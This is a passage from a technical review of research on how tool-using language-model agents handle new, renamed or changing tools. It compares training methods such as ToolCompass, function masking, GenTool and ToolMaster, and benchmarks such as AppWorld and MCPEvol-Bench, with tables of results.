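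In a further test, a retriever supplied five candidates per task, and ToolLLaMA completed 64.0%, 64.0% and 60.5% of tasks at the three levels. This is closer to a test of selection, but the retriever had its own training data. In *STUN-Bench*, Chakraborty, Trieu and Gupta (2026) examined the pool of instructions used to train ToolBench's retriever. The pool contained every query in StableToolBench, a later version of the benchmark. Every correct tool from the two single-service groups of "unseen" tools also appeared as a label on other instructions in the pool. They found no step in the released code that excluded those tools.

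### What has replaced these splits

The three levels from ToolLLM are still in use. *ToolOmni* (2026), for example, tests on them with GPT-5 Mini as the judge. Chakraborty and colleagues use a stricter version that removes every training item that labels or names any of 172 held-out tools. They trained the same retriever on two equally large samples, one with such items and one without. The right tool was among the first five results for 92.9% of held-out queries with those items and 87.3% without them, so earlier exposure added 5.6 points. This result applies only to the retriever and doesn't affect ToolLLaMA's main results, where the model received the correct functions directly.

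How strictly researchers define "unseen" can also change which method looks better. Chakraborty and colleagues tested a system that chooses a tool for each new request using stored past requests as well as tool descriptions. When the stored requests covered every test tool, the system chose correctly for 58.7% of test requests, compared with 52.8% using descriptions alone. When they removed the stored requests for held-out tools, the figure fell to 42.2%. A stricter filter for near-copies of the test requests had already cut it to 48.0% in a single run, so overlap in wording accounts for some of the drop.

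According to *ACCORD* (2026), researchers have shifted from large collections such as ToolBench to realistic environments whose tools and data formats the agent doesn't know in advance. The paper gives the example of AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications in which agents must complete whole tasks across several applications. The benchmark reserves some applications for testing.

Researchers still have no agreed vocabulary. In their survey of agent research, Qi and colleagues distinguish new tasks, new tools and new environments. They classify GPT4Tools as a test of new tasks with a closed toolset, even though it includes eight new tools.

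### Many new tools with similar jobs

Tools low on the scale of novelty can still be hard to choose among. *Chain-of-Tools* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested selection among 1,836 tools, of which 999 appeared in training and 837 only in the test. Each tool looks up one kind of fact in a database, such as where a person was born. They all belong to one broad function class, and the difficulty is telling them apart.

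Their system leaves the language model unchanged. One small network turns the model's internal state for a question into a vector, and a second does the same for each tool's name and description. The system chooses the tool whose vector has the largest dot product with the question's vector. A new tool needs only a description, as in AutoTool. The comparison system is ToolkenGPT, which has no token for a new tool.

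| System, with LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Correct on seen tools | Correct on unseen tools |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Tools | 35.1% | 10.4% |
| ToolkenGPT | 23.8% | 0.0% |

A random choice among 1,836 tools would be right about 0.05% of the time, so Chain-of-Tools clearly learned something that transfers. But its accuracy on unseen tools is less than a third of its accuracy on seen ones. The right unseen tool was among its five best matches for 33.7% of questions, which suggests that it could often use the description to narrow the choice to a few tools but not to pick the right one.

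Wu and colleagues also counted how often each system called a seen tool when an unseen one was right. They present the counts as a chart with one bar for each of the 999 seen tools and give no total. ToolkenGPT's mistakes are concentrated on a few tools, while those of Chain-of-Tools are spread more evenly. ToolkenGPT could choose only seen tools, so it could not answer any of the 1,066 questions about unseen ones correctly. Chain-of-Tools was wrong on about 955 of them, but without a total it is unclear how many of those mistakes were calls to seen tools and how many were calls to the wrong unseen tool.

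### New applications and how a model groups its calls

Fang and colleagues provide the most detailed test of new applications. They trained two models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, on 90 AppWorld tasks, none of which required Amazon or Gmail. They tested the models on 168 tasks that needed only the other applications and 417 that needed at least one Amazon or Gmail tool. In each task, the model writes short pieces of code, receives the results, and can look up each application's tools and their documentation. A task counts as a success if the applications end up in the right state.

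Fang and colleagues first trained the 9B model with ordinary GRPO and examined its internal state at the end of each tool call. In a two-dimensional plot of these states, the calls were grouped by application rather than by function. A model organised this way is unlikely to treat a product search on Amazon like the song search it practised on Spotify, and in testing it often tried unrelated tools before it found a useful one. The paper doesn't show the same plot for the model before GRPO, so reinforcement learning may have preserved this grouping instead of creating it.

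Their method, ToolCompass, adds a term to the training objective that groups calls by function. A small added network turns the internal state at the end of each call into a vector *z* of length 1. Each function class *k* has a prototype *μ*ₖ, a running average of the directions of its recent calls, also of length 1. The probability that a call belongs to class *k* is

*p*(*k* | *z*) = exp(*μ*ₖ·*z*/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*μ*ⱼ·*z*/τ),

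where τ is 0.4 and the sum runs over all classes. This formula follows from modelling each class as a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is like a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. The first part of the added loss is the average of −log *p*(*c* | *z*) over the calls in a batch, where *c* is the correct class.

Suppose there are three classes: searching, controlling playback and deleting. A Spotify search has dot products of 0.2, 0.6 and 0 with their prototypes, perhaps because most Spotify calls in training controlled playback. Dividing the dot products by 0.4 gives the exponents, so the probability that the call is a search is e^0.5/(e^0.5 + e^1.5 + 1), or 23%, and the loss is 1.46. If training changes the dot products to 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the probability rises to 74% and the loss falls to 0.31. An Amazon search in the same position would have the same low loss, so searches from different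 applications end up close together.

The second part of the loss keeps the classes apart. For each class in the batch, it takes the average direction of the calls, *z̄*ₖ, and computes

log[(1/(*K* − 1)) Σ exp(*z̄*ₖ·*μ*ⱼ/τ)],

where *K* is the number of classes and the sum runs over every class *j* except *k*. This quantity grows as the calls of one class approach the prototypes of others. The full objective is the GRPO loss plus 0.02 times the sum of the first part and twice the second. The added network and the prototypes are needed only in training, and the method uses no labels for the held-out tools.

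The table gives the percentage of AppWorld tasks that each model completed.

| Training | 4B, familiar applications | 4B, new applications | 9B, familiar applications | 9B, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.33 | 56.83 | 70.83 | 61.15 |
| GRPO with ToolCompass | 70.63 | 64.75 | 78.17 | 70.02 |
| MatchTIR | 69.05 | 53.96 | 75.60 | 58.27 |
| GRPO with PAFT | 60.12 | 51.56 | – | – |

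On tasks with new applications, ToolCompass adds 7.9 points for the smaller model and 8.9 for the larger one, or 33 and 37 more completed tasks. It also improves two other training methods. The largest gain on new applications, 10.7 points, comes from combining it with a method that fine-tunes the 9B model on its own successful attempts.

It is less certain that these gains come from better transfer. The smaller model gained more on familiar applications (12.3 points) than on new ones, so ToolCompass may partly be a better way to train on any tools. The best evidence for transfer is a comparison with a simpler loss, which trains an ordinary classifier on the same function labels. That loss raised the smaller model's success by 10.7 points on familiar applications but by only 0.5 on new ones. It only requires separating searches from deletions, which is possible even when Amazon and Spotify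 searches remain far apart. Bringing those searches together seems to be what helps with a new application.

### Why trial calls matter

An agent in a new application often has to call a tool to find out how it behaves. In one Amazon task, the agent had to buy earbuds and choose the cheaper of two gift-wrapping options. The ToolCompass model tried to add gift wrapping before the product was in the cart, got an error, and added the product. It also guessed the identifiers of the payment card and address, got another error, and looked them up. It completed the order in 29 calls.

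The training method MatchTIR rewards individual calls for matching a reference solution, which discourages such trials. On the earbuds task, the model trained with it stopped after 15 calls without trying to check out. Over all tasks, compared with GRPO, MatchTIR raises success considerably on familiar applications but lowers it on new ones by 2.9 points, or 12 tasks out of 417, for both model sizes. That loss is small, but four other methods that reward individual steps show much the same pattern. On new applications, all four fall below GRPO with the smaller model, and three do with the larger one.

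Making more calls is not enough either. On tasks with new applications, the GRPO model averaged 31.6 calls, of which a language-model judge classed 12.8 as unproductive. The ToolCompass model averaged 26.5 calls, of which 4.1 were unproductive, but made more useful trials (12.6 against 10.5). MatchTIR's model made only 4.2 useful trials. The judge agreed with the final human-reviewed labels on 86% of a sample of 200 calls, so small differences in these counts mean little.

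PAFT, which trains a model on altered names and errors, worked well in Lv and colleagues' sandbox, but it scores 5.3 points below plain GRPO on new applications. Practice with renamed tools may therefore not prepare an agent for a new application. However, Lv and colleagues designed PAFT for supervised fine-tuning, and Fang and colleagues adapted it to GRPO for this comparison, so the result does not directly test the original method.

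### New function classes

To test new function classes, Fang and colleagues used FTRL, a benchmark in which the agent answers questions by calling tools from a list supplied with each question. They had sorted its 4,545 tools into nine function classes. They removed three classes from training: calculating and measuring, analysing and summarising, and identifying and classifying. They then tested Qwen3.5-4B on questions that required at least one tool from those classes.

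| Training | Sub-questions solved per call | Share of sub-questions solved | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.84 | 64.09 | 56.70 |
| GRPO with ToolCompass | 53.02 | 70.21 | 60.42 |

Both models could use tools with types of function that were missing from this training, and ToolCompass added 3.7 points to the combined score. The reason for the gain is unclear, because the added loss has no prototype for a class that is missing from training. Fang and colleagues think function labels teach the model a more general representation of what a tool does, which it combines with its existing knowledge and the tool descriptions.

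Fang and colleagues don't give the number of questions or the variation between training runs, and a question that needs one new function may also need familiar ones. They also give no score for Qwen3.5-4B before the fixed-toolset training, although the model had surely already learned what calculating and summarising are. The results therefore show that a model trained on a fixed toolset can use new classes of function, but not that the training taught it to do so.

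In a separate test, Fang and colleagues held out five subject areas of FTRL, such as health and sports, but kept all the function classes in training. The ToolCompass model solved 80.2% of the sub-questions that involved these areas, compared with 70.2% in the test with new function classes. The gap is consistent with new functions being harder than new subjects, but the questions differ and the first test has only 32. The two tests' combined scores are not comparable, because the combined score in the test with new classes equals the harmonic mean of the two averages, while the main tests appear to average a separate score for each question.

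The researchers also trained the 4B model on one benchmark and tested it on the other. With GRPO, it completed 57.2% of AppWorld tasks after training on AppWorld and 53.0% after training on FTRL, which has different tools and a different way of calling them. With ToolCompass, the scores were 66.4% and 60.5%. Changing the entire training toolset lowered the score by only about four points with GRPO and six with ToolCompass. Much of the model's ability on AppWorld may predate either training stage or come from general habits such as correcting a failed call.

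### New combinations

An agent can use each tool on its own and still fail to combine them. *CompoWorld* (2026) cites earlier work on web tasks in which success on single tasks did not reliably carry over to combinations, so it trains agents on new combinations of services.

*Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) measures the problem with familiar web-page components. As the number of components in a task rose from three to eight, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 85% to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 97% to 46%. The greater number of chances for error explains only part of the drop. If each component failed independently, the three-component results would imply success rates with eight components of about 65% for Qwen3-8B and 92% for GPT-4o-mini. However, all the components appeared on one page, so the agents also had more to read. The result is only indirect evidence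 about tool selection, because the agents used web pages instead of tools with written descriptions.

Whether training can teach a new combination may depend on the model's earlier training. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) uses small artificial tasks, which let the researchers control what a model saw in pretraining. A model that had seen two operations only separately scored 0% when it had to perform them in sequence, and GRPO brought no improvement because there were no successful attempts to reinforce. When pretraining included just a few combined examples, GRPO improved performance on the combination, even if the GRPO tasks contained only single operations. A tool-using agent may therefore be able to learn a combination that is new in the current training stage only if it saw something similar in an earlier one.

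Transfer does not decline steadily as tools become more novel. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* provides the clearest contrast within a single experiment. Its RL model handled new names for all twelve tools but not a new order of dependencies among them. Current models can handle new applications, although their success depends on whether training allows trial calls. The hardest choices in these studies are among many similar tools, as in Chain-of-Tools, and in tasks that combine familiar tools in an unfamiliar way. A new function class might be as hard, but the only direct test is too narrow to settle that.

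## Whether varying the tools during training helps

Most of the agents described so far trained on tools that never changed, and they coped with some later changes much better than with others. Developers can prepare an agent for more of these changes by varying the tools in its training data. The easiest way is to rewrite the names and descriptions of existing tools. Developers can also change which tools accompany a request, or add tools that do new things. Each kind of variation keeps the agent from relying on a different shortcut, so some may help more than others.

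### Random names and reworded descriptions

Lin and colleagues introduced function masking with their Hammer models in 2024. During training, it replaces the name of each function and parameter with a random string, both in the candidate list and in the demonstrated call. For example, `search_tickets` might become `kX81q` but keep its description as a function that returns fares between two cities. To produce the right call, the model has to read the descriptions and copy the matching string from the list.

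Masking removes the ambiguity of a fixed toolset. In the mixed selection rule from earlier, *w* is the weight on remembered names. A random name has a remembered score of 0, so masking leaves only the description scores, multiplied by 1 − *w*. The last column shows the resulting SFT penalty, using the same scores for the Lisbon flight as before.

| Weight on names, *w* | Right tool's probability, ordinary names | Right tool's probability, random names | Penalty, random names |
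|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 63% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 84% | 33% | 1.10 |

With random names, training favours *w* = 0, and this remains true if developers mask only some of the examples.

A real model might follow a more complicated rule, though, reading the descriptions when the names look random and relying on the names when they look normal. Masking also never pairs a familiar name with the wrong description, which was one of the hardest cases in Lv and colleagues' sandbox, so a model trained this way hasn't practised overriding a misleading name.

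Lin and colleagues tested masking by randomising the names in a benchmark called Seal-Tools. An earlier function-calling model, xLAM-1B, did much worse with the random names, while Hammer's performance fell far less. Hammer had practised with random names, so this is weak evidence about how it handles other changes. Lin and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model with their method and compared it with xLAM-7B, which came from the same model family and was trained on the same 60,000 examples. Across five test sets with ordinary names, the average F1 for choosing functions was 85.4 with their method and 72.6 for xLAM-7B, though xLAM-7B did better on both parts of the API-Bank benchmark. Masking wasn't the only difference, because Hammer's training also included 7,500 extra examples in which the right answer was to call nothing.

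Lin and colleagues isolated the effect of masking better in a smaller experiment. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on Seal-Tools for one pass through the data, changing only the share of masked examples between runs. More masking slowed learning on Seal-Tools but improved results on API-Bank. This is good evidence that hiding names can help with a different set of tools, at least for a small model after a short run.

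In later work, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ToolPRM*, used masking to train a second model that guides the agent. As the agent writes a call, this second model scores each part of it, such as the function name and each argument, and the system keeps only the most promising partial calls. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a common benchmark with ordinary tool names, gave these results for a 1.5-billion-parameter agent:

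| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 82.79% |
| With a scoring model trained without masking | 84.90% |
| With a scoring model trained with masking | 85.61% |

Masking therefore accounts for 0.7 points of a 2.8-point gain. It also made the training set four to five times larger, so some of those 0.7 points may come from the extra data. The model tested judges tool calls, so the result doesn't show how masking affects the agent's own choices.

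In *AdaReasoner*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2026) changed more of each tool's definition and found a much larger effect. Their agents answer questions about images with tools that locate objects, draw paths, insert puzzle pieces or read text. To randomise a definition, they replaced the names of the tool and its parameters with random strings and had another language model reword the descriptions.

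They first trained a seven-billion-parameter model to imitate demonstrations of jigsaw puzzles. They then trained it with RL on jigsaws, on finding safe paths across maps of a frozen lake, and on questions about web pages. In the test, every tool had a new definition but did the same job as before. The table gives percentage scores on one benchmark for each kind of task.

| Training | Maps | Jigsaws | Web pages |
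|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 45.7 | 68.1 |
| Ordinary demonstrations only | 29.4 | 83.5 | 36.6 |
| Randomised demonstrations only | 30.4 | 77.9 | 35.6 |
| Ordinary demonstrations, then ordinary RL | 28.0 | 59.2 | 80.4 |
| Randomised demonstrations, then ordinary RL | 47.3 | 90.6 | 82.7 |
| Randomised demonstrations, then randomised RL | 78.9 | 83.5 | 80.9 |

Randomising the demonstrations made little difference before RL. After RL, the model trained with ordinary definitions did no better on maps than the untrained model, while the fully randomised model scored 51 points higher. On jigsaws, however, randomising only the demonstrations worked better than full randomisation.

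The last three rows used the same tasks and stages of training, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of varied definitions. Song and colleagues changed the tools' names and wording together, so the test can't separate the effects of the two. It also doesn't cover new kinds of tools, because every test tool had a counterpart in training that did the same job. PAFT, which also renames tools in training, likewise helped in its own sandbox but not in AppWorld's new applications.

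### The same request with different candidate lists

Giving tools random names doesn't teach a model to change its answer when a better tool appears. GenTool, the method that He and colleagues use to vary candidate lists, addresses this. They started with 800 requests that each needed one tool, and had GPT-4o write weaker versions of those tools. For each weaker tool, GPT-4o also wrote ten requests that this tool could handle fully and the original only in part. The better tool therefore depends on the request, so a model can't reliably choose it by preferring one name.

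The training data repeat each request with different lists of tools, as in the earlier restaurant example. In a "zero-to-one" pair, the first list has no useful tool and the second adds one. In a "weak-to-strong" pair, the first list has only a weak tool and the second adds a strong one. The other tools on each list are those whose text is most similar to the right tool's, which makes the choice harder.

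The model ranks all the candidate tools, then writes a call to the top-ranked one. Without the ranking step, tool-selection accuracy fell from 90.2% to 83.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 80.3% to 69.4% for Mistral-7B. The trained models called their top-ranked tool more than 99% of the time, but they correctly ranked useful tools above a direct answer and irrelevant tools below it in only 71% to 80% of cases.

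The next table gives selection accuracy in per cent. "Seed data" means ordinary fine-tuning on the original 800 cases, and "half-sample" means training on only one example from each pair.

| Model | No training | Seed data | Half-sample | GenTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.0 | 31.6 | 61.5 | 86.3 |
| Phi-3.5-3B | 24.2 | 55.5 | 80.8 | 87.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.3 | 18.3 | 51.0 | 80.3 |
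| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.5 | 48.1 | 60.5 | 90.2 |

The seed-data comparison changes far more than the variety of lists. GenTool's training set has 26,042 examples, over 30 times as many as the seed data, and includes cases where the model should call nothing. The half-sample comparison is a closer test of the pairs, though it also halves the data. But the GenTool paper reports that training on 30% of the paired data gave 78.6% accuracy, higher than three of the four half-sample scores, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

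He and colleagues divide their tests into four scenarios, depending on whether the query and the right tool appeared in training. The table shows the scores of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Scenario | What training contained | Test cases | GenTool | Weak-to-strong pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen query, unseen tool | The query, with no useful tool or only a weak one | 2,996 | 92.8% | 90.2% |
| Seen query, seen tool | The query with a weak tool, and the strong tool with another query | 3,072 | 88.6% | 31.6% |
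| Unseen query, unseen tool | Neither the query nor the right tool | 448 | 80.6% | 84.4% |
| Unseen query, seen tool | The tool, with another query | 728 | 91.6% | 73.9% |

On seen queries, GenTool beats the strongest baseline by an average of 18.4 points with unseen tools and 34.1 points with seen ones. On unseen queries, it beats the half-sample version by only 2.8 and 3.2 points.

The tests with seen queries require the model to give up an answer it learned. For example, it may have learned to answer a restaurant question directly because no tool could help, and the test then adds a restaurant guide. A half-sample model was trained on one tool list and one answer for each query, so it can memorise the answer and ignore the list. In GenTool's paired data, the right answer to the same query depends on which of two lists it comes with, so the model has to use the list.

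This skill is useful because users will keep making familiar requests after a company adds a better tool. But the result is mainly evidence that paired lists stop a model from memorising answers to particular requests. Seen queries make up 84% of the test cases, so the overall scores don't show how little the pairs add on new ones. When the query and the tool are both new, the gain is 2.8 points, or about 13 of the 448 cases, and a single score near 80% on that many cases has a standard error of about 1.9 points.

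Llama-3.1-8B also did better on those cases after training only on weak-to-strong pairs, which gave it less practice in declining to use a tool. Adding lists with no useful tool may have made it decline too often. As the number of related tools in training grew, accuracy on unseen tools first fell and then rose.

He et al. also put the pairs into prompts as demonstrations, without training. GPT-4o chose correctly 84.3% of the time with pairs and 79.2% with examples drawn at random from the pairs. GPT-4o mini did worse with pairs, at 66.9% compared with 76.2%. The benefit of paired lists therefore varies between models even without training.

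### What narrow fine-tuning can take away

Ordinary fine-tuning on the seed data reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy in selecting tools from 45.3% to 18.3%, a loss of earlier abilities that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Mistral was the only one of the four models to become worse at selecting tools, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in naming parameters fell from 60.7% to 42.7%.

The losses were more common when He and colleagues trained the models only on examples related to the test. Three of the four models then selected tools less accurately than before training, with Mistral's accuracy at 11.6%. He and colleagues conclude that the models memorise tools without understanding how to use them. Part of the fall may have a simpler reason, which is that in the scenarios above, the training example for a test query often has a direct answer or a weak tool as its solution. A model that memorised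 these solutions would be wrong once the list of tools improved.

Training on correct demonstrations can do similar damage, though the causes are less obvious. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* trained two models to imitate successful tool-use sequences from a stronger model. On TMDB, a benchmark that uses a film database outside the training data, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 69% to 65% and Qwen3-8B's fell from 79% to 70%. Both models improved on ToolHop, another outside benchmark, which requires chains of calls. RL didn't always prevent the damage, since one RL method reduced Qwen2.5-7B's TMDB score to 56%.

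AdaReasoner gives a clearer case of training that is too narrow. After the model was trained on demonstrations of jigsaws alone, its score on web pages fell from 68.1% to 36.6%. With randomised tool definitions, the score was 35.6%. It rose above 80% only after RL on data that included web pages, with or without randomised definitions. A model can therefore lose skill at one kind of task while learning another, even when the tool definitions are randomised.

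A model's ability to decline to call a function can suffer in the same way. Lin and colleagues found that training on more examples of correct function calls made their small model worse at recognising when no function was suitable. They then varied the mix within a fixed total of 10,000 examples and got the best overall results when about 10% had no suitable function. Because the total was fixed, this result reflects the mix of examples rather than the amount of data. If an agent's tools may disappear, some of its varied training examples have to list no useful tools.

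### Practice with unfamiliar tools

Even a varied set of training tools doesn't include the new tool an agent will encounter next. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* therefore introduces ToolMaster, which trains a model to try its tools before it starts the task. In one example, the model has a familiar `search()` tool and a new one, `jokes_of_the_day()`. A model that often encountered `search()` in training may default to it, even though only the new tool returns what the user wants. Trying both tools first would show the model which one to use.

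The researchers created the demonstrations by having DeepSeek-V3.1 test tools with sample inputs, use the results to plan, and correct its mistakes. The smaller model imitated 1,500 of these demonstrations and then trained with RL on 800 more requests. The full method averaged 66.4% on StableToolBench with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 61.5% when the demonstrations went straight to a solution.

Both versions trained on the same source of tools, so the five-point gain comes from demonstrations that contain trials and corrections, not from a greater variety of tools. These demonstrations are also longer and lead the model to make more calls at test time. On the outside benchmarks, ToolMaster raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 69% to 86% on TMDB and from 16.7% to 37.4% on ToolHop. The newer Qwen3-8B could already do much of what the training taught, and it gained less, moving from 79% to 82% on TMDB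 and from 38.6% to 45.0% on ToolHop.

Trial calls can also have unwanted side effects outside a sandbox. An agent can safely test a weather service, but a trial call to a booking tool may buy a ticket. The researchers warn about this and recommend safeguards or an isolated copy of the environment.

Song and colleagues left a path-finding tool called A* out of training and added it at test time. On one benchmark of frozen-lake maps, their seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding safe paths rose from 44.8% to 62.3%. But its accuracy at checking whether a given path was safe fell from 94.2% to 80.0%, because it also called A* on these tasks, where the tool was no help. Another version, which had learned to reflect on its mistakes, found safe paths with 84.3% accuracy without A* and 55.2% with it.

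When the researchers made A* available during RL, the scores reached 96.3% for finding paths and 99.2% for checking them. The model learned to call A* to find paths but almost never to check them. After this training, A* was no longer a new tool. The experiment shows that a model can find and operate an unfamiliar tool and still need feedback to learn when not to use it.

### Larger collections of tools

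Another option is to train on so many tools that any new one is likely to resemble a familiar one. For *MetaToolAgent*, Fang, Mayer and colleagues (2026) built a data set of 9,377 question-and-answer pairs covering 155 tools in seven domains. They trained with meta-learning, a family of methods that use many related tasks to make a model better at learning or handling the next one. They report that this approach did significantly better than other methods on unseen tools. This result supports meta-learning, but it doesn't show how much the variety of tools contributed.

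Other researchers generate whole environments, each with its own tools and data. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, a 2025 survey, argues that varied environments keep agents from overfitting to particular patterns of action more effectively than new tasks in the same environment do. It also warns that each additional environment tends to help less than the one before.

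Experiments have found that adding training environments raises scores, but by less as the number grows. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score across four test domains rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978. The score on one of the four, a web-search test, rose from 7% to 47%. Most of the improvement came before the number of environments reached 500. On a much smaller scale, *EnvFactory* (2026) compares 50, 75 and 85 environments and reports a larger gain from the first increase than from the second, partly because the first added 25 environments and the second only ten.

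These curves support building more environments, but they are weaker evidence that variety itself helps, because an extra environment normally brings extra tasks, and a model usually improves with more practice of any kind. *EnvFactory*'s full set has 2,575 tasks, or about 30 per environment. If the smaller sets had proportionally fewer tasks, the model trained on 50 environments had about 1,500, and the comparison mixes the effect of new tools with the effect of more training.

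Developers can also vary how an application presents its tools. *WEFT* (2026) describes controlled experiments that vary the tasks, how the application discloses tools to the model, and the software that runs the agent. The paper says this diversity broadened the training distribution, but attributes the system's overall results to several other improvements as well, including more stable sampling and finer assignment of credit for rewards.

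### More tools or more tasks?

A better test compares training on new tools with training on more tasks for the old ones, using the same amount of data for each. Two studies from 2026 come close to doing this.

In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 373 working tools for general use, finance, biology, medicine and academic research. Their method runs the tools first and then writes a question that the results can answer, so each task has a solution. Each task also has its own shuffled list of 15 to 50 tools, so the tools, their combinations and their order all vary.

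To compare variety with quantity, Chen and colleagues kept the training set at 12,000 examples and widened the pool of tools from one domain to four. Separately, they kept the same two search and browsing tools and increased the data from 12,000 examples to 48,000. The varied data led to better results on benchmarks outside the training distribution, even with a quarter as many examples. In another comparison, with equal data and training budgets, the model trained only on search and browsing did well on similar tasks but transferred poorly to others, and on some of those it did worse than the untrained model.

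This is strong evidence against collecting ever more data for two tools. But the subjects and forms of the questions changed along with the tools, so the results don't show whether the model got better at choosing tools. A model that practised on medical questions may do better on a clinical benchmark only because it has learned how such questions work.

Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, studied the same trade-off on a much larger scale. Their system, SynthAPI, had a language model write 64 applications with 10,472 tools in total. The applications cover areas such as shopping, music and finance, and each has its own database. The number of training tasks is

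*N* = *A* × *T* × *S*,

where *A* is the number of applications, *T* the number of tasks per application, and *S* the number of different databases used with each task. With *S* = 1, for example, a developer could get 4,096 tasks from 8 applications with 512 tasks each, or from 64 applications with 64 tasks each. Both sets contain the same number of tasks, but the second has about eight times as many tools.

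The researchers trained 849 models of four sizes on different mixtures of training data. Each model learned by imitating one successful demonstration per task, and was tested on applications and tools that weren't used in training. As the number of tasks grew, adding applications became more effective than writing more tasks for the old ones. Reusing the same tasks with different databases also became more effective than writing new tasks. So it helped to vary what the tools returned, as well as the tools themselves.

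Szot and colleagues then fitted a formula to predict a model's score from the composition of its training data. They tested it on the quarter of runs that used the most computation, some of which used up to 16 times as much as any run used for fitting. The formula's average error on a normalised score was 0.029, compared with 0.171 for a formula based only on the number of tasks. Training sets of the same size can evidently differ considerably in how useful they are, and the difference is regular enough to predict.

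Here too, a new application brings different tasks, data and rules along with new tools, and an agent could benefit from any of these. Every agent also started with the same few commands for listing applications and reading a tool's documentation, so practice across many applications may mainly teach it to look things up before acting. That habit would be valuable in a new deployment, but it is a different skill from choosing well among tools whose descriptions are already in view. The median application has 144 tools, so even the less varied training sets were far larger than Lv and colleagues' set of twelve.

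To prepare a model for new applications, the best evidence favours adding whole applications to the training data, once the developer has a good number of tasks for each existing one. Randomising tool definitions has the best support when familiar functions come with new names and wording, and it requires far fewer resources than adding applications. Varying the list of candidate tools is most useful when the best tool for a familiar request has changed. A developer whose tools change in all these ways would have reason to combine the methods, although none of these experiments measures how much each would add to the others.

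None of these studies compares an agent trained on a fixed toolset with one trained on a changing toolset while keeping the tasks and amount of data the same. Song and colleagues come closest to keeping the tasks the same, but they vary only the tools' definitions. The Chen and Szot studies vary the tools themselves and control the number of examples, but the tasks change too. Their results are good reason to prefer varied training data, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from a better rule for choosing tools.

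## Inventories that change after deployment

Zou and colleagues simulated an evolving toolset by adding new tools to AutoTool's list once and leaving the old ones unchanged. Companies that maintain real tools also reword descriptions, change inputs, merge tools and shut services down, so an agent may have trouble with a tool it used correctly a month earlier.

### How quickly real tools change

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran weekly tests for three months on 1,869 remote servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. The share of servers that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to updates that broke compatibility, but the errors they cite ("bad request" and "internal server error") could also come from servers that nobody maintains.

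They also examined the published histories of 515 servers, with 9,273 versions in total. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. The histories differ in length, so these percentages aren't yearly rates. Over time, servers tended to gain tools and parameters, and their descriptions grew longer.

The six most common changes were the same for remote servers and published versions: rewording a tool description, rewording a parameter description, adding a tool, adding an optional parameter, replacing a tool, and rewording a description while adding an optional parameter. A typical update keeps a tool's name but changes what the agent reads about it. The survey has no separate category for renaming, which many of the experiments on memorisation rely on.

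### Eleven kinds of change

Old versions of servers often no longer run, so Liu and colleagues simulated updates for their benchmark. In each round, Claude Opus 4.5 chose one kind of change for a server and rewrote the server's code. Another language model, DeepSeek-Chat, then generated tests for the altered tools. The table lists the 11 kinds of change, with examples for the travel agent.

| Level | Change | Example |
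|---|---|---|
| Tool | Addition | The ticket company adds `trip_finder` |
| | Replacement | `find_fares` takes over from `search_tickets` |
| | Removal | `get_weather` goes, and another tool takes over its forecasts |
| | Integration | `trip_finder` arrives, and related descriptions change to fit it |
| Parameter | Expansion | `search_tickets` gains an optional maximum price |
| | Constraint | The travel date becomes compulsory |
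| | Pruning | `search_tickets` loses its currency setting |
| | Refactoring | A parameter comes or goes, and the tool's description changes with it |
| Description | Tool | New wording for what `search_tickets` does |
| | Parameter | New wording for what counts as a city |
| | Both | New wording for the tool and its parameters |

The benchmark has 201 tasks and 123 servers, with 1,272 tools in total. On average, a task comes with about 26 tools and takes 4.4 calls. Each agent attempts every task on the original servers, again after three rounds of changes to them, and again after five. The agent always receives the current tool descriptions, so a model that reads them carefully has a fair chance of completing the task.

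DeepSeek-Chat scores each attempt from 1 to 10 for how fully it meets the user's request. Liu and colleagues subtract the standard deviation of a task's three scores from their mean, then average the results over all tasks to get an Evolutionary Competency Score (ECS). An agent that scores 9, 5 and 9 on a task has a mean of 7.67 and a standard deviation of 2.31, so its result for that task is 5.36. Three scores of 8 would give a result of 8.

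Including the mean prevents an agent from ranking highly just because it fails consistently. *ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark of mathematics problems with tools, shows the risk of measuring stability alone. When the researchers replaced the right tools with distractors, the small Qwen2.5-7B kept 65% of its earlier success, the highest share of any model. The model may have recovered well or made little use of the right tools in the first place.

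The ECS ignores the order of the scores, so an agent that improves from 5 to 9 gets the same penalty as one that falls from 9 to 5. It also ranks Gemma 4 31B above GPT-5.1, although GPT-5.1 had the higher average score at all three stages.

### What the changes did to the scores

The table gives average task scores for 8 of the 12 models that Liu and colleagues tested.

| Model | Original servers | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Overall change | ECS |
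|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% | 5.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% | 5.22 |
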